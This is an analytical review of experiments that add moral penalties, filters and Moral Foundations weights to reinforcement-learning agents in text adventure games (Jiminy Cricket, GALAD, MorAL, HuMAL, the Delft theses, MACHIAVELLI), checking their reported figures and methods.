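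The comparison between reward shaping and a penalty at the moment of choice is harder to interpret, because the penalties differed in size by a factor of 20. If a killing earns 3 points and the reward penalty is 0.5, the agent still gains 2.5 points and learns to kill. Subtracting 10 from the action value at the moment of choice makes the same act worth about −7. Under softmax at T = 1, a penalty of 0.5 on an action's value only multiplies its odds by 0.61, whereas a penalty of 10 nearly bans it. The result shows that a heavy, immediate penalty works better than a light one that has to be learned, but not that reward shaping would be weaker with an equal penalty. Student theses at Delft later varied the weight and the selection rule on these games.

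The two methods also differed much less with the classifier (1.90 against 2.15) than with the oracle (0.13 against 1.26). A heavier penalty affects only the acts the agent's judge flags, and the classifier missed many wrong acts under both methods. Using graded classifier scores instead of a threshold made the agent worse on both measures because it added noise.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. The agent completed 3.96% of the games, more than any other version, but its Immorality was 2.44. For grade 3 wrongs alone, however, it scored 0.040, compared with 0.054 for the agent with the standard classifier. Killings and other grave acts therefore made up only a small part of the total, and most of the harm came from wrongs such as theft, trespass and rudeness.

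### Harm during training and two wrong figures

The agent with the classifier penalty on its action values took immoral actions less often than the unpenalized agent at every stage of training, because the classifier had been trained to recognize immoral actions before the first game began.

The benefit is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Both the conference version and the later revision state that the classifier penalty reduced Immorality by 64% overall and lowered it in 23 of the 25 games. The tables in both versions show a 39% reduction, with improvement in 22 games. The other three, *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*, got worse.

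The 64% probably comes from dividing the difference by the lower number instead of the higher one, since (3.13 − 1.90)/1.90 is about 0.65. The same error would explain why the paper describes a fall in running time from 5.04 to 3.95 hours as 28%, when it is 22%. The paper also describes a fall in memory use from 9.06 to 2.52 gigabytes as 360%, which is impossible and appears to be the higher number divided by the lower one. In the conference version, Hendrycks and colleagues also label the difference in total harm during training a 60% reduction. If they again divided by the lower number, the true reduction was about 38%, close to the 39% at the end of training.

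### A moral classifier trained on a comic strip

In the same year, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues tested a similar idea in three much smaller games they had built themselves (*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, 2021). Their "normative prior" is a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier gives each act two raw scores, N for how proper it seems and B for how improper it seems.

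They compared three ways of using these scores:

- The first multiplies the game reward by N.
- The second multiplies the game reward by N − B, so a reward for an improper act can become a loss.
- The third leaves the reward alone and multiplies the agent's preference for each action by N − B before softmax sampling. They call this policy shaping, although it multiplies the logarithmic scores behind the probabilities, whereas Griffith and colleagues multiplied the probabilities themselves.

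In the superhero game, the agent can stop a bank robbery through violence or by a longer, peaceful route. An agent trained on game reward alone learned to prefer violence because it was quicker. Both agents with modified rewards almost always took the peaceful route, while the agent with modified preferences usually did.

The results were different in a game set in a post office, where the agent earns points for stamping forms and loses the chance to earn points for one form each time it helps a customer. The agents with modified rewards almost never helped. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost points. A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, is that helping earns a game reward of 0, which remains 0 when multiplied by any moral score. The agent with modified preferences helped much more often and earned about 40% of the highest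 score that any agent achieved.

Multiplying a preference by N − B can make an improper act more likely, because preferences can be negative. For example, if the agent gives an improper act a preference of −2 and N − B is −1, the new preference is +2. Subtracting a penalty cannot cause this reversal.

The classifier was also unreliable outside the comic strip. On average, it gave "go south" a higher probability of being improper (0.365) than "beat informant" (0.290) or "shoot robbers" (0.289). Crowdworkers had written three descriptions of each action, and Al Nahian and colleagues trained agents with the second reward formula on each set of descriptions. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions in the superhero game. With the third, it chose a mix of peaceful and violent actions. Only the wording differed between the sets, so the wording changed how the agent behaved.

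### GALAD: removing harmful commands from the list

A penalty makes a harmful command less attractive, but the command stays on the list. The agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues built in 2022, called GALAD, instead uses moral judgement to train the model that writes the list. They took transcripts of text games outside Jiminy Cricket and had Delphi, their large model of moral judgement, rate each command in its context. The list-writing model then learned from each example in proportion to

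1 − P(bad)

where P(bad) is the probability Delphi gave to the command being bad. A command with a P(bad) of 0.9 has a tenth of the influence of one with a P(bad) of 0, so the list-writing model learns to propose it less often. Delphi has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and running it on every turn would be slow. The list-writing model has only 117 million, and Delphi isn't needed once training is over.

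Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored severity grades and counted harm to the agent as well as to others, so their scores cannot be compared with the Immorality scores above. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

| Agent | Harmfulness | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| Classifier penalty | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| Classifier penalty, more training data for the list | 2.16 | 3.62 |
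| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD with a penalty on action values | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| GALAD with a penalty in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| GALAD with an oracle penalty on action values | 0.45 | 3.52 |
| GALAD trained to favour harmful commands | 2.20 | 3.49 |

The GALAD paper reports that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with the next best agent. That figure is for harm per percent of progress, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. The agent in the third row is a fairer comparison, because its list-writing model learned from the same transcripts as GALAD's. GALAD did 42% less harm than that agent and made slightly more progress.

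Adding a penalty to GALAD helped only when the penalty came from an oracle. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think the extra penalties made learning noisier. The non-oracle penalties also came from a smaller version of the moral model, which may have added errors that GALAD's filter had avoided. The oracle penalty reduced harm by almost two-thirds, so the filter alone had let many harmful commands through.

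The version trained to favour harmful commands did 75% more harm than GALAD and made less progress. This fits the evidence from the random agent that most of the harm in these games earned no reward, at least in the parts the agents reached.

GALAD's filter has no moral weight that a designer can adjust during play. If a small theft would prevent a murder, the theft may not be among the actions the agent can choose from. A penalty on action values leaves the theft available, so the agent can still choose it if the difference in value is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

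### MorAL: learning from the agent's own best episodes

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) were concerned in *Stay Moral and Explore* that some wrongs are necessary to get through a game. In *Zork I*, for instance, the player has to steal a lantern to progress. Their agent, MorAL, averages two policies with the formula that Mujtaba and colleagues later used, and gives the moral policy a mixing weight, α, of 0.14.

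The model that lists the commands also gives each one a probability, and it serves as the moral policy. MorAL saves its highest-scoring episodes, preferring shorter ones when scores are tied. Every 2,000 steps, it retrains the model to imitate the commands in those episodes, giving less weight to commands that a classifier rates as more immoral.

Shi's (2025) doctoral thesis covering this work, *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, gives results for 15 of the games. The table shows results as MorAL's components are added one at a time, and includes the classifier penalty of Hendrycks and colleagues for comparison.

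| Version | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term or imitation | 3.35 | 4.96 |
| Imitates its best episodes | 3.62 | 7.16 |
| Also gives immoral commands less influence | 2.81 | 6.78 |
| Also mixes the two policies (full MorAL) | 2.11 | 5.83 |
| Classifier penalty | 2.23 | 4.90 |

MorAL did 5% less harm than the classifier penalty and made 19% more progress, so its main advantage is in playing the games. The comparison favours MorAL because it trained for 50,000 steps, while the older agents trained for only 15,000. The older agents' game-by-game harm scores match those that Hendrycks and colleagues published, so they come from those shorter runs.

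Adding the mixture reduced harm by 25%. With α = 0.14, a harmful command keeps at least 86% of the probability it has under the task policy, so harm could fall by at most 14% if the agent had the same task policy and met the same situations. The rest of the reduction must come from a change in what the agent learned or in the situations it reached. Its progress also fell by 14%, so it may have met fewer opportunities to do harm.

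To encourage exploration, MorAL switches from the mixture to the task policy alone once an episode has lasted longer than any saved episode. The morally trained model still generates the list of candidate actions, but the agent has less moral guidance in choosing among them when it is most likely to face unfamiliar situations.

### HuMAL: correcting the classifier with human ratings

The oracle results show how much a better classifier could help, and human feedback is one way to improve the classifier. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) built HuMAL, an agent that asks people to rate a small selection of its moves. HuMAL saves its best episodes and uses the moral classifier to select moves that seem morally important. It then uses the ratings to retrain both the classifier and the list-writing model. On a scale down to −3, a command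 rated −1 has two-thirds of its normal influence on the list-writing model, one rated −2 has a third, and one rated −3 has none. When choosing a command, HuMAL subtracts a penalty from the value of each flagged command, as Hendrycks and colleagues' agent does.

The main experiment used the games' own annotations instead of human ratings. On ten games, Shi reports an Immorality of 1.01 and a completion of 6.75% for HuMAL, compared with 1.75 and 6.10% for the original classifier penalty. Shi describes this as 73% less immorality, but the reduction is 42%. The 73% figure, like the 64% figure, comes from dividing the difference by the lower number.

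Retraining the classifier accounted for most of the reduction in harm, while retraining the list-writing model mainly helped the agent make progress. When Shi retrained only the classifier, Immorality was 0.98 and completion was 5.90%, compared with 1.63 and 7.03% when Shi retrained only the list-writing model.

However, HuMAL learned from the same annotations that Shi used to score it, in the same games. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the annotations only for evaluation, because a real designer would not have a moral label for every possible act. The experiment shows that a classifier can adapt to a known set of judgements from a limited number of examples, but not that it would do as well in a game where nobody had given it feedback.

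Shi also ran a small experiment in which four human participants from different cultural backgrounds each trained their own agent on *Zork I*, rating about 1,050 moves on average. Each participant then rated the conduct of all four agents. The agents received an average Immorality of 1.07 from their own trainers and 1.88 from the other participants. Differences in strictness can't explain this, because every participant rated every agent. Shi concludes that the agents had learned their trainers' personal values. Participants may instead have judged an agent more leniently when they knew it was theirs, and the thesis does not describe any attempt to hide which agent was which.

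### Counting the harm that follows an action

All these agents judge each command only by how wrong it is in itself. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethics in Action* that this is short-sighted, because a slightly wrong command can open a route that involves less harm overall. A heavy penalty on each immoral act would keep the agent from ever taking that route.

Their agent learns a second value for each action, M(s,a), which estimates the total discounted harm from that action onward. It learns M in much the same way as Q, with a moral cost in place of the reward. After each step, it moves M(s,a) towards

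c + γM(s′,a′)

where c is 1 if the act was immoral according to the games' annotations and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action its policy would take next. The agent then looks for a policy with high task value and low expected M. In the gate example, such an agent would learn that opening the gate leads to harm, even though opening it is harmless in itself.

A Lagrange multiplier sets the moral weight to keep expected harm under a cap. Li and colleagues compared this agent with an unconstrained version of the same learner, using learning curves from three games. The constrained agent did less harm in all three. It scored the same as the unconstrained agent in *Suspect*, but lower in *Zork I* and *Witness*. They ran each method three times and gave no table of results, so it is hard to say exactly how much the constraint reduced harm or lowered scores.

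They also compared starting weights of 5 and 10. The choice made less difference to their agent than to one with a fixed oracle penalty. They attribute this to the weight adjusting itself during training, but the weight can hardly have moved. Its step size was 0.0001 and training lasted 15,000 steps. With one update per step, as in their algorithm, the weight would rise by only 1.5 even if expected harm exceeded the cap by a full unit throughout. An agent that started at 5 would still have a much lower weight than one that started at 10. More likely, both weights were already large enough, since M also counts later harm.

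In another experiment, the agent also adjusted the step size as it learned. This reduced harm in *Witness* with both starting weights, but in *Moonmist* it helped only with a starting weight of 10. Li and colleagues conclude that the best settings vary by game.

### Low harm in the first few percent of a game

The main limitation of all these results is that the agents completed little of the games. On the full set of 25 games, every learning agent completed less than 4% on average. MorAL and HuMAL averaged 5.83% and 6.75%, but they were tested on smaller selections of games, on which the older agents also did better than their overall average.

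An agent that makes little progress in a game can have a low Immorality score because it never reaches many of the situations where it could do harm. Expert players who start from the beginning finish the games with an average Immorality of 22.76, compared with 3.47 for the unpenalized agent from the same starting point. The oracle agent's Relative Immorality of 0.04 is lower than the experts' 0.14, but the agent stopped long before most of the points where a player has to do wrong to continue, so the lower figure does not mean that it could finish the games with less harm.

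Games vary widely in how much harm they require. The expert walkthrough of *Deadline* involves no harm to others, so all the harm the agents did there was avoidable. The walkthrough of *Zork II* has an Immorality of 37.60, and an agent that refused to do anything wrong might be unable to follow it. On average, the penalties reduce performance only slightly, mostly because harm is common but rarely necessary in the openings of games.

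There is some evidence that moral restraint reduces game completion by a larger proportion when agents get further. In the 25-game experiments, the oracle penalty reduced completion from 3.68% to 3.52%, a relative loss of 4%. MorAL reached 7.16% by imitating its best episodes, but only 5.83% after Shi added the two moral components, a relative loss of 19%. The methods and the games differ, so this is only suggestive.

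More capable players could provide a better test. Shi's thesis also describes a planner with no moral term, in which a language model guides a search through possible moves. The planner averaged 48.7 of the 350 available points in *Zork I*, or about 14%.

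## Argmax against softmax, and small weights against huge ones

Hendrycks and colleagues had their agents sample commands by softmax at a temperature of 1, so their results don't show what argmax would have done with the same moral term. In June 2023, five bachelor students at Delft University of Technology gave the same kind of agent a more detailed moral score. Between them, they tried both argmax and softmax, and weights from 1 to 100,000. All five trained agents on a single game, *Suspect*, and most ran each setting only once or twice. Their studies are too small to show which setting is best, but they show how an agent's behaviour can go wrong under each.

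### Five moral scores in place of one

The students took their scores from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed to describe how people make moral judgements. In the theory, these judgements draw on several separate concerns, each pairing a virtue with a vice. The students used five: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. De Leeuw (2023) also lists a sixth, liberty and oppression, in *NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text*. People weigh the concerns differently. In the United States, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the five more evenly. The theory describes people's moral concerns without trying to justify them. Sagar (2026) notes in *Patronus*, a master's thesis from the same university,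 that critics have also questioned the choice of foundations and how widely the findings apply.

In *Suspect*, the player is a reporter who has to solve a murder. The students scored the game's 116 annotated actions, 107 bad and nine good, from −3 to 3 on each of the five foundations. In the order above, killing someone scores (−3, 0, −1, −2, −2), taking an object that isn't yours (0, −2, 0, −2, 0) and dancing with another guest (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). They had hoped to predict the scores with a program, but the better of the two they tried recognized only 10 of 465 morally salient actions in the games' walkthroughs. Their agents therefore mostly used the hand-made scores as an oracle.

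The agent chooses between commands using

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + λ Σ wᵢqᵢ(a)

where qᵢ is the score on foundation i and wᵢ is that foundation's share of the moral term. The shares add up to 1. Good actions have positive scores here, so the sum is the moral score m with its sign reversed. Unlike the penalty that Hendrycks and colleagues used, this term also adds value to good actions.

### Argmax and softmax on the same game

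Timmerman (2023), in a thesis that shares its main title with the original Jiminy Cricket paper, compared softmax and argmax directly. The weight λ was 1, and Timmerman divided the scores by 3 so that they ran from −1 to 1. One agent had no moral term, one gave each foundation a share of 0.2, and five each used a single foundation with a share of 1. Timmerman trained each of the seven agents once with softmax and once with argmax, for up to 10,000 steps from five starting points. Training ended early if the score had not risen within 5,000 steps.

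| Foundations on | Softmax: immorality | Completion (%) | Ratio | Argmax: immorality | Completion (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 2.88 | 2.11 | 2.91 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| All five | 4.41 | 1.42 | 3.09 | 0.26 | 0.00 | – |
| Care | 5.27 | 1.53 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 2.77 | 0.50 |
| Fairness | 5.15 | 1.01 | 5.08 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| Loyalty | 5.98 | 1.92 | 3.12 | 5.52 | 2.41 | 2.30 |
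| Authority | 3.80 | 1.01 | 3.75 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 3.44 |
| Purity | 5.25 | 1.84 | 2.85 | 4.32 | 5.18 | 0.83 |

Relative Immorality is the ratio of harm to percent progress. The thesis gives it as 3.43 for purity under softmax, but dividing the harm of 5.25 by the progress of 1.84% yields 2.85.

The weight had much more effect under argmax. With all five foundations on, harm fell by 27% under softmax and by 91% under argmax, compared with an agent that used the same rule and no moral term. Most of this difference comes from how each rule makes a single choice. Timmerman states that the task values also lay between −1 and 1. On that scale, softmax at T = 1 is close to random. If one command is worth 1 and 39 others are worth −1, the agent picks the best one only 16% of the time. With all five foundations on, taking an object carries a penalty of 0.27, which under softmax multiplies the odds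 of choosing it by 0.77. Under argmax, the same penalty prevents the theft whenever a harmless command is worth nearly as much.

The same arithmetic explains why authority alone reduced harm more than all five foundations together under softmax. Taking an object scores −2 on authority, so with a share of 1 the penalty is 0.67, which cuts the odds of the agent taking it by about half. Spreading the shares evenly shrinks the penalty for any act that violates only one or two foundations. Loyalty had almost no effect, perhaps because only 12% of the annotated actions in *Suspect* involve it, by De Leeuw's count, compared with 49% for authority.

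However, argmax also reduced harm when there was no moral term. Immorality fell from 6.08 to 2.91 and completion from 2.88% to 1.62%. Part of the apparent moral benefit of argmax therefore does not come from the moral term. An agent that chooses almost at random will hit people and take their belongings for no reason. Argmax may prevent this, but it may also stop the agent from doing much at all.

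### Loops that lower or raise the harm score

Timmerman found that argmax agents tended to repeat themselves. If a command changes nothing in the game, the agent faces the same situation again, the language model proposes the same commands, and the network gives them nearly the same values, so the agent makes the same choice. Those values change with training, but slowly. A softmax agent will eventually pick a different command.

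In the logs of the loyalty agent, Timmerman found the command "Enter phone" repeated 60 times. Each attempt makes the player hit their head on the telephone, which scores −1 on care, but this agent's moral term covered only loyalty. An episode with 60 such attempts has an immorality of at least 60, so one such episode in every eleven would be enough to produce the agent's average of 5.52. That average is nearly twice the harm of the argmax agent with no moral term, and it largely reflects these repeated attempts to enter the telephone.

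The care agent also got stuck, but on a harmless action. Dancing has a positive care score, so the agent kept dancing and harmed nobody while it did. The annotation describes dancing as good "the first time", but the moral term rewarded it every time. An agent that earns points for repeated rescues has the same problem, although here the bonus can cause repetition without any planning, because argmax picks dancing again whenever it is on the list.

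A loop of neutral commands also lowers measured harm. Suppose two agents each steal on 5% of the turns when they are free to move around, and an episode lasts 100 turns. On average, an agent that keeps moving commits five thefts, while one that gets stuck repeating a harmless command after 40 turns commits two. The second agent's harm is 60% lower only because it got stuck. Harm fell by 52%, from 6.08 to 2.91, in Timmerman's agents without a moral term, so loops could account for the whole drop. Timmerman did not count how many salient actions each agent was offered, so there is no way to tell whether they do.

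In a poster about the project, *Pluralist approach in generating and processing morally-aligned text*, Timmerman concludes that argmax performs better overall because its relative immorality is lower, but is less reliable because of the loops. The ratio was lower under argmax for all six agents that have one, and lowest for the agent that kept dancing. But the agent with the least harm, which had all five foundations on, has no ratio because it made no progress. The authority agent's ratio of 3.44 depends on a completion of 0.19%, and would have been about 2.3 if completion had been 0.29%.

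The poster's other finding is that strict enforcement of care, loyalty or purity improves completion. "Strict" means using argmax instead of softmax, which raised completion for those three agents but lowered it for the other four. *Suspect* has only 21 points, so even the purity agent's 5.18% amounts to about one point per episode at most. That agent also did more harm than the argmax agent with no moral term, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that strict moral enforcement caused its success. With one run per setting, these differences could easily be chance.

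In the university repository's abstract for the thesis, Timmerman instead concludes that relative immorality is lowest with no moral constraints. This is true of the softmax agents but not of the argmax agents. Under softmax, every moral term reduced completion by a larger proportion than it reduced harm.

### A weight of 4 against a very large one

Șerbănescu (2023), in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, compared three agents that gave the five foundations equal shares and started from the beginning of *Suspect*. The first used a weight of 4, which a genetic algorithm had picked as the best balance between morality and progress. The second used a very large weight, so the game values mattered only when moral scores were tied. The third ignored the game values. The moral score in the table adds up good and bad acts, so a negative score means the bad acts outweigh the good.

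| Agent | Moral score | Final completion | Peak completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 4 | −0.82 | 1.34% | 2.95% |
| Very large weight | 0 | 1.81% | 2.31% |
| Morality only | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The agent with the very large weight took no immoral actions and ended with more progress than the agent with a weight of 4, although its peak was lower. Șerbănescu treats the peak as the main result and calls the weight of 4 the best performer. The two final scores differ by about 0.1 points per episode, so neither ranking means much. The more useful result is that an agent could avoid every annotated wrong and still make some progress. Timmerman had inferred from the argmax agent that stayed at 0% that some harm was necessary to progress in *Suspect*. Șerbănescu's agent is a counterexample, at least for the opening.

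An agent with a large moral weight behaves differently from one that uses morality alone, because most commands in a text game are morally neutral. When every option is neutral, the agent with a large weight can still choose by its game values, as Șerbănescu explains on a poster about the project. The morality-only agent had no basis for choosing and never got far enough to find a good deed to do. Șerbănescu stopped its training after 5,000 steps.

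### A weight of 100,000

Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, reached a much more negative conclusion, that agents with a severe moral weight "perform extremely poorly". Lubbers used a weight of 100,000 to stand for infinity and tested four extreme agents. Two were meant to seek good actions and two to seek bad ones, and in each pair one agent took game values into account while the other ignored them. Most of the four got stuck almost at once. In a separate comparison, an agent with no moral term reached 7% completion, while agents with a weight of 10 never got above 3%.

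The two theses agree more in their results than in their conclusions. Of Lubbers's four extreme agents, only the one that combined game values with a large weight on good actions made progress, and the same design worked for Șerbănescu. In both theses, the agent that gave weight only to good actions made no progress. Lubbers's other two stuck agents were set to favor wrong actions. An agent that keeps hitting itself because its weights favor doing so is not evidence against a large penalty for harm.

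There is some doubt, however, about which agent was which. The formula in Lubbers's thesis subtracts the weighted moral score, but the students' annotations already give wrongs negative scores, so subtracting them would reward wrongs. If the code followed this formula, the agent that made progress was the one that sought out wrongs.

The theses still disagree about how much a moral term costs, and several differences between them could be responsible:

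- **The comparison.** Șerbănescu had no agent without a moral term, so the finding that a large weight costs little is relative to a weight of 4. Lubbers compared a weight of 10 with no moral term at all.
- **Chance.** The language model's list of commands can vary a great deal from run to run, and Șerbănescu accepts that the agent with the very large weight may have been lucky. Lubbers mentions a run that reached only about 1%. Timmerman's softmax agent with no moral term completed 2.88% of the same game, averaged over five starting points, compared with 7% for Lubbers's. Two versions of nominally the same agent thus differ by more than most of the moral effects that the students were trying to measure.
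- **Good deeds on the list.** With a weight of 100,000, any action with a positive score beats every neutral one. If the list includes dancing, washing one's hands or petting the dog, an agent that chooses by argmax will do that for as long as it stays on the list. Șerbănescu's agent took only two good actions in its whole run, so it seems to have escaped this trap by not being offered the bait.

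Setting all positive scores to zero is a simple fix for the last problem. A very large weight then works as a veto on wrongs, and the agent chooses among the remaining actions by their game values.

A large weight may also have interfered with learning. The students give conflicting accounts of whether the moral score entered the target that the network learns from. Timmerman writes that the network learns only from progress in the game. Șerbănescu says the same when describing the method, but later recommends fixing the code so that the moral score is no longer "incorrectly integrated" into learning. If the score did enter the target, then with a weight of 100,000, a single good deed on the next list could add tens of thousands to it. A network fitting numbers of that size would have little chance of learning from a reward of one point.

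### Searching for the best weight

Boudier (2023), in a thesis with the same main title as Lubbers's, used a genetic algorithm to look for the weight that would minimize harm without hurting progress. The algorithm starts with 12 random weights, trains an agent with each for 7,500 steps and scores the results. The weights that win small tournaments become the parents of the next generation, with occasional random changes. After 12 generations the weights had converged on about 95, and Boudier recommends 93.

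Harm fell as the weight rose and was close to zero from a weight of about 45. Completion varied with no visible relation to the weight. Each agent's score was its average completion plus its moral score, so once harm had reached zero, only random variation in completion could separate one weight from another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that 45 was enough than that 93 was best. Completion varied widely even between agents with the same weight, so Boudier suspects a problem with how the agent learns to value progress.

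Șerbănescu's weight of 4 came from the same kind of search, and De Leeuw took a weight of 43 from one of its earlier generations. A method that gives 4, 43 and 93 for one game has not found an optimum. The weights do make some sense as penalties. Șerbănescu's description suggests that the scores entered the formula on their original scale from −3 to 3. If so, and if each foundation had a share of 0.2, a weight of 4 subtracts 0.8 for the mildest wrong, a score of −1 on one foundation. That is less than a single game point. A weight of 45 subtracts 9, and a weight of 93 almost 19, in a game with 21 points. Some minor wrongs would therefore still be worth doing at a weight of 4, but almost none would be at 45. Timmerman applied a weight of 1 to scores divided by 3, which subtracted less than 0.07 for the same act, so the students' weights are not on a common scale.

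De Leeuw's experiment is another sign of how noisy these runs were. It compared the hand-made scores with MoralStrength, a program that scores a sentence using a dictionary of morally loaded words. Even when MoralStrength was given the annotators' full descriptions of the salient actions in *Suspect*, it recognized only 32% of them as having any moral content. Yet the agent that used MoralStrength behaved better than the agent that used the hand-made scores at a weight of 10, and worse at a weight of 43. There is no obvious reason why a poor scoring method would outperform a good one at only one of the two weights, and De Leeuw calls the results inconclusive.

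### Liberal, moderate and conservative agents

Three years later, Sagar tested the five foundations on a larger scale, using five games: *Zork I*, *Zork III*, *Hitchhiker*, *Cutthroats* and *Enchanter*. A language model, Qwen3-14B, read the existing annotations and marked each foundation as upheld, violated or irrelevant. The agent then chose by softmax from

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

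with λ set to 10. Each vice or virtue is 1 if the action involves it and 0 otherwise. The shares wᵢ came from surveys of Americans who described themselves as liberal, moderate or conservative. A fourth agent, called vanilla, gave all five foundations the same share.

| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.118 | 6.43% |
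| Moderate | 0.237 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.143 | 6.35% |
| Vanilla | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 6.29% |
| Conservative | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 5.82% |

An agent with no moral term completed 6.55%, and one with the classifier penalty of Hendrycks and colleagues completed 5.00%. Per percent of progress, the vanilla agent's violations averaged 0.03 for each foundation, compared with 0.09 with no moral term and 0.10 with the classifier penalty. This is a large reduction with almost no loss of progress, but Sagar used the same labels to steer the agent and to score it, while the classifier agent had to judge each command without seeing them. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent given an ordinary oracle penalty, which had already reduced harm to almost nothing in the original experiments.

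The labels also contain many errors. Three runs of the language model agreed closely, but that shows only that the model was consistent. Sagar alone checked a sample of 150 labels, and agreed completely with 71% and disagreed completely with 19%. One error changed the results. *Enchanter* stops players with a warning when they try to walk into danger, and the model labelled this as care. The agents therefore received a bonus for approaching quicksand. When *Enchanter* was excluded, their apparent virtue fell to nearly zero, while the reduction in wrongs remained.

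The profiles had much less effect than you would expect from their names. The liberal agent did the least harm and the conservative agent the most, as expected from their shares for care, but their scores for harm, the vice paired with care, differed by only 11% (0.79 and 0.88). At T = 1, the penalty for an act that violates care alone is 2.62 for the liberal agent and 1.95 for the conservative one. If both agents gave the act the same task value and had the same alternatives, the conservative agent's odds of choosing it would be almost twice as high. Most of the remaining harm may therefore have come from situations in which the agents had no better option, where the shares make little difference. The moderate agent cheated least, although the liberal agent had the larger share for fairness.

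Comparing the vanilla and conservative agents gives a rough idea of how much completion varies by chance. Their shares differ by at most 0.015, so their penalties for any single violation differ by at most 0.15. Yet their completion differed by 0.47 percentage points, several times the gap between the liberal and moderate agents. Sagar reports no repeated training runs, so the ranking of the profiles by completion is probably mostly noise.

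Sagar also plots completion against moral balance, which is virtue minus vice per percent of progress. The Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, consists of the moderate agent, the liberal agent and the agent with no moral term. The moderate agent has the best moral balance, but it also exploited the error in *Enchanter* most. The liberal agent did slightly less total harm than the moderate one and made slightly more progress, so the moderate agent drops off the frontier if only wrongs count. That leaves the liberal agent and the agent with no moral term, which completed 0.12 percentage points more but did far more harm.

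### An experiment that would separate the rule from the weight

Timmerman trained each agent with the selection rule it later used, so the argmax and softmax agents differed in their experiences, the values they learned and the parts of the game they reached, as well as in how they chose actions. To isolate the effect of the selection rule, a researcher would train a network, freeze its values and then apply both rules to them. The agents should start from the same points in the game and receive the same commands from the language model whenever they reach the same situation. Half of the networks should be trained with softmax and half with argmax, since values learned under one rule may suit that rule better.

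Each network would then play at several weights, including zero, and at several temperatures. The runs at zero weight would show how much harm argmax prevents without any moral term. Several temperatures are needed because a single comparison at T = 1 cannot distinguish a fault in softmax from a temperature too high for the scale of the values. Further runs could use Timmerman's proposed safeguard, which makes the agent try something else after it has repeated a command a certain number of times.

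The experiment would need many random seeds. If completion varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is plausible given the spread in the Delft results, a simple comparison needs about 63 runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Testing both rules on the same frozen networks should reduce that number, because differences between networks would affect both rules alike.

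On every turn, the researcher should record which salient actions are on the list, which action the agent takes, and whether the agent has been in the same situation before. If argmax agents take a smaller share of the harmful actions they are offered than softmax agents do, the selection rule is preventing harm. If they take the same share but are offered fewer, they are probably stuck in a loop or have reached a part of the game with fewer chances to do harm, and the researcher can tell which from the record of repeated situations.

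## Steering an agent after training by mixing in a moral policy

In the Delft experiments, each new moral weight required training a new agent. In November 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues tried to avoid this retraining. They train an agent once, for points alone, then freeze it and apply moral judgement only while it plays. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a larger set of text games than Jiminy Cricket, and compared it with an earlier method that applies a moral penalty during training.

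### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each scene the player picks from a short list of actions, so the agent doesn't need a language model to propose commands. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe a scene in which a masked hunter called Renfrew holds the player at gunpoint until a friend distracts him. The player can then shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. One of the game's achievements is to eliminate him, so an agent that plays for achievements has a reason to shoot.

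The labels cover three kinds of harm:

- **Ethical violations** come in 13 types, including killing, stealing, deception and breaking promises. The score counts the violations in a playthrough.
- **Power** adds up the agent's physical, economic and social influence and its effect on people's well-being.
- **Disutility** counts the scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

Language models wrote the labels for the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and these correlated well with human labels, according to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, by a programmer who later rewrote the benchmark's code.

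Mujtaba and colleagues report points as a percentage of those available in the game. An agent that picks actions at random scores 100 on each kind of harm, so a score of 162 means 62% more harm than random play. The harm scores are totals for a whole playthrough, so an agent that reaches a bad ending early will score low, and one that keeps returning to the same harmful scene will score high.

Pan and colleagues set aside 30 games for testing. They picked games in which agents trained for reward behaved badly, which partly explains the finding that such agents do more harm than random ones. Mujtaba and colleagues narrowed the 30 to ten. They dropped two games with more than 2,000 scenes to save training time, then chose games that contained all ten of the most common violations and in which those violations were frequent. Their results therefore apply to games with many opportunities for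 violations, and a typical game would probably show smaller differences between agents.

### The artificial conscience

Pan and colleagues also built an agent with an "artificial conscience". It works much like the classifier penalty in Jiminy Cricket, but has separate penalties for immorality, disutility and power-seeking:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ λₖhₖ(s,a)

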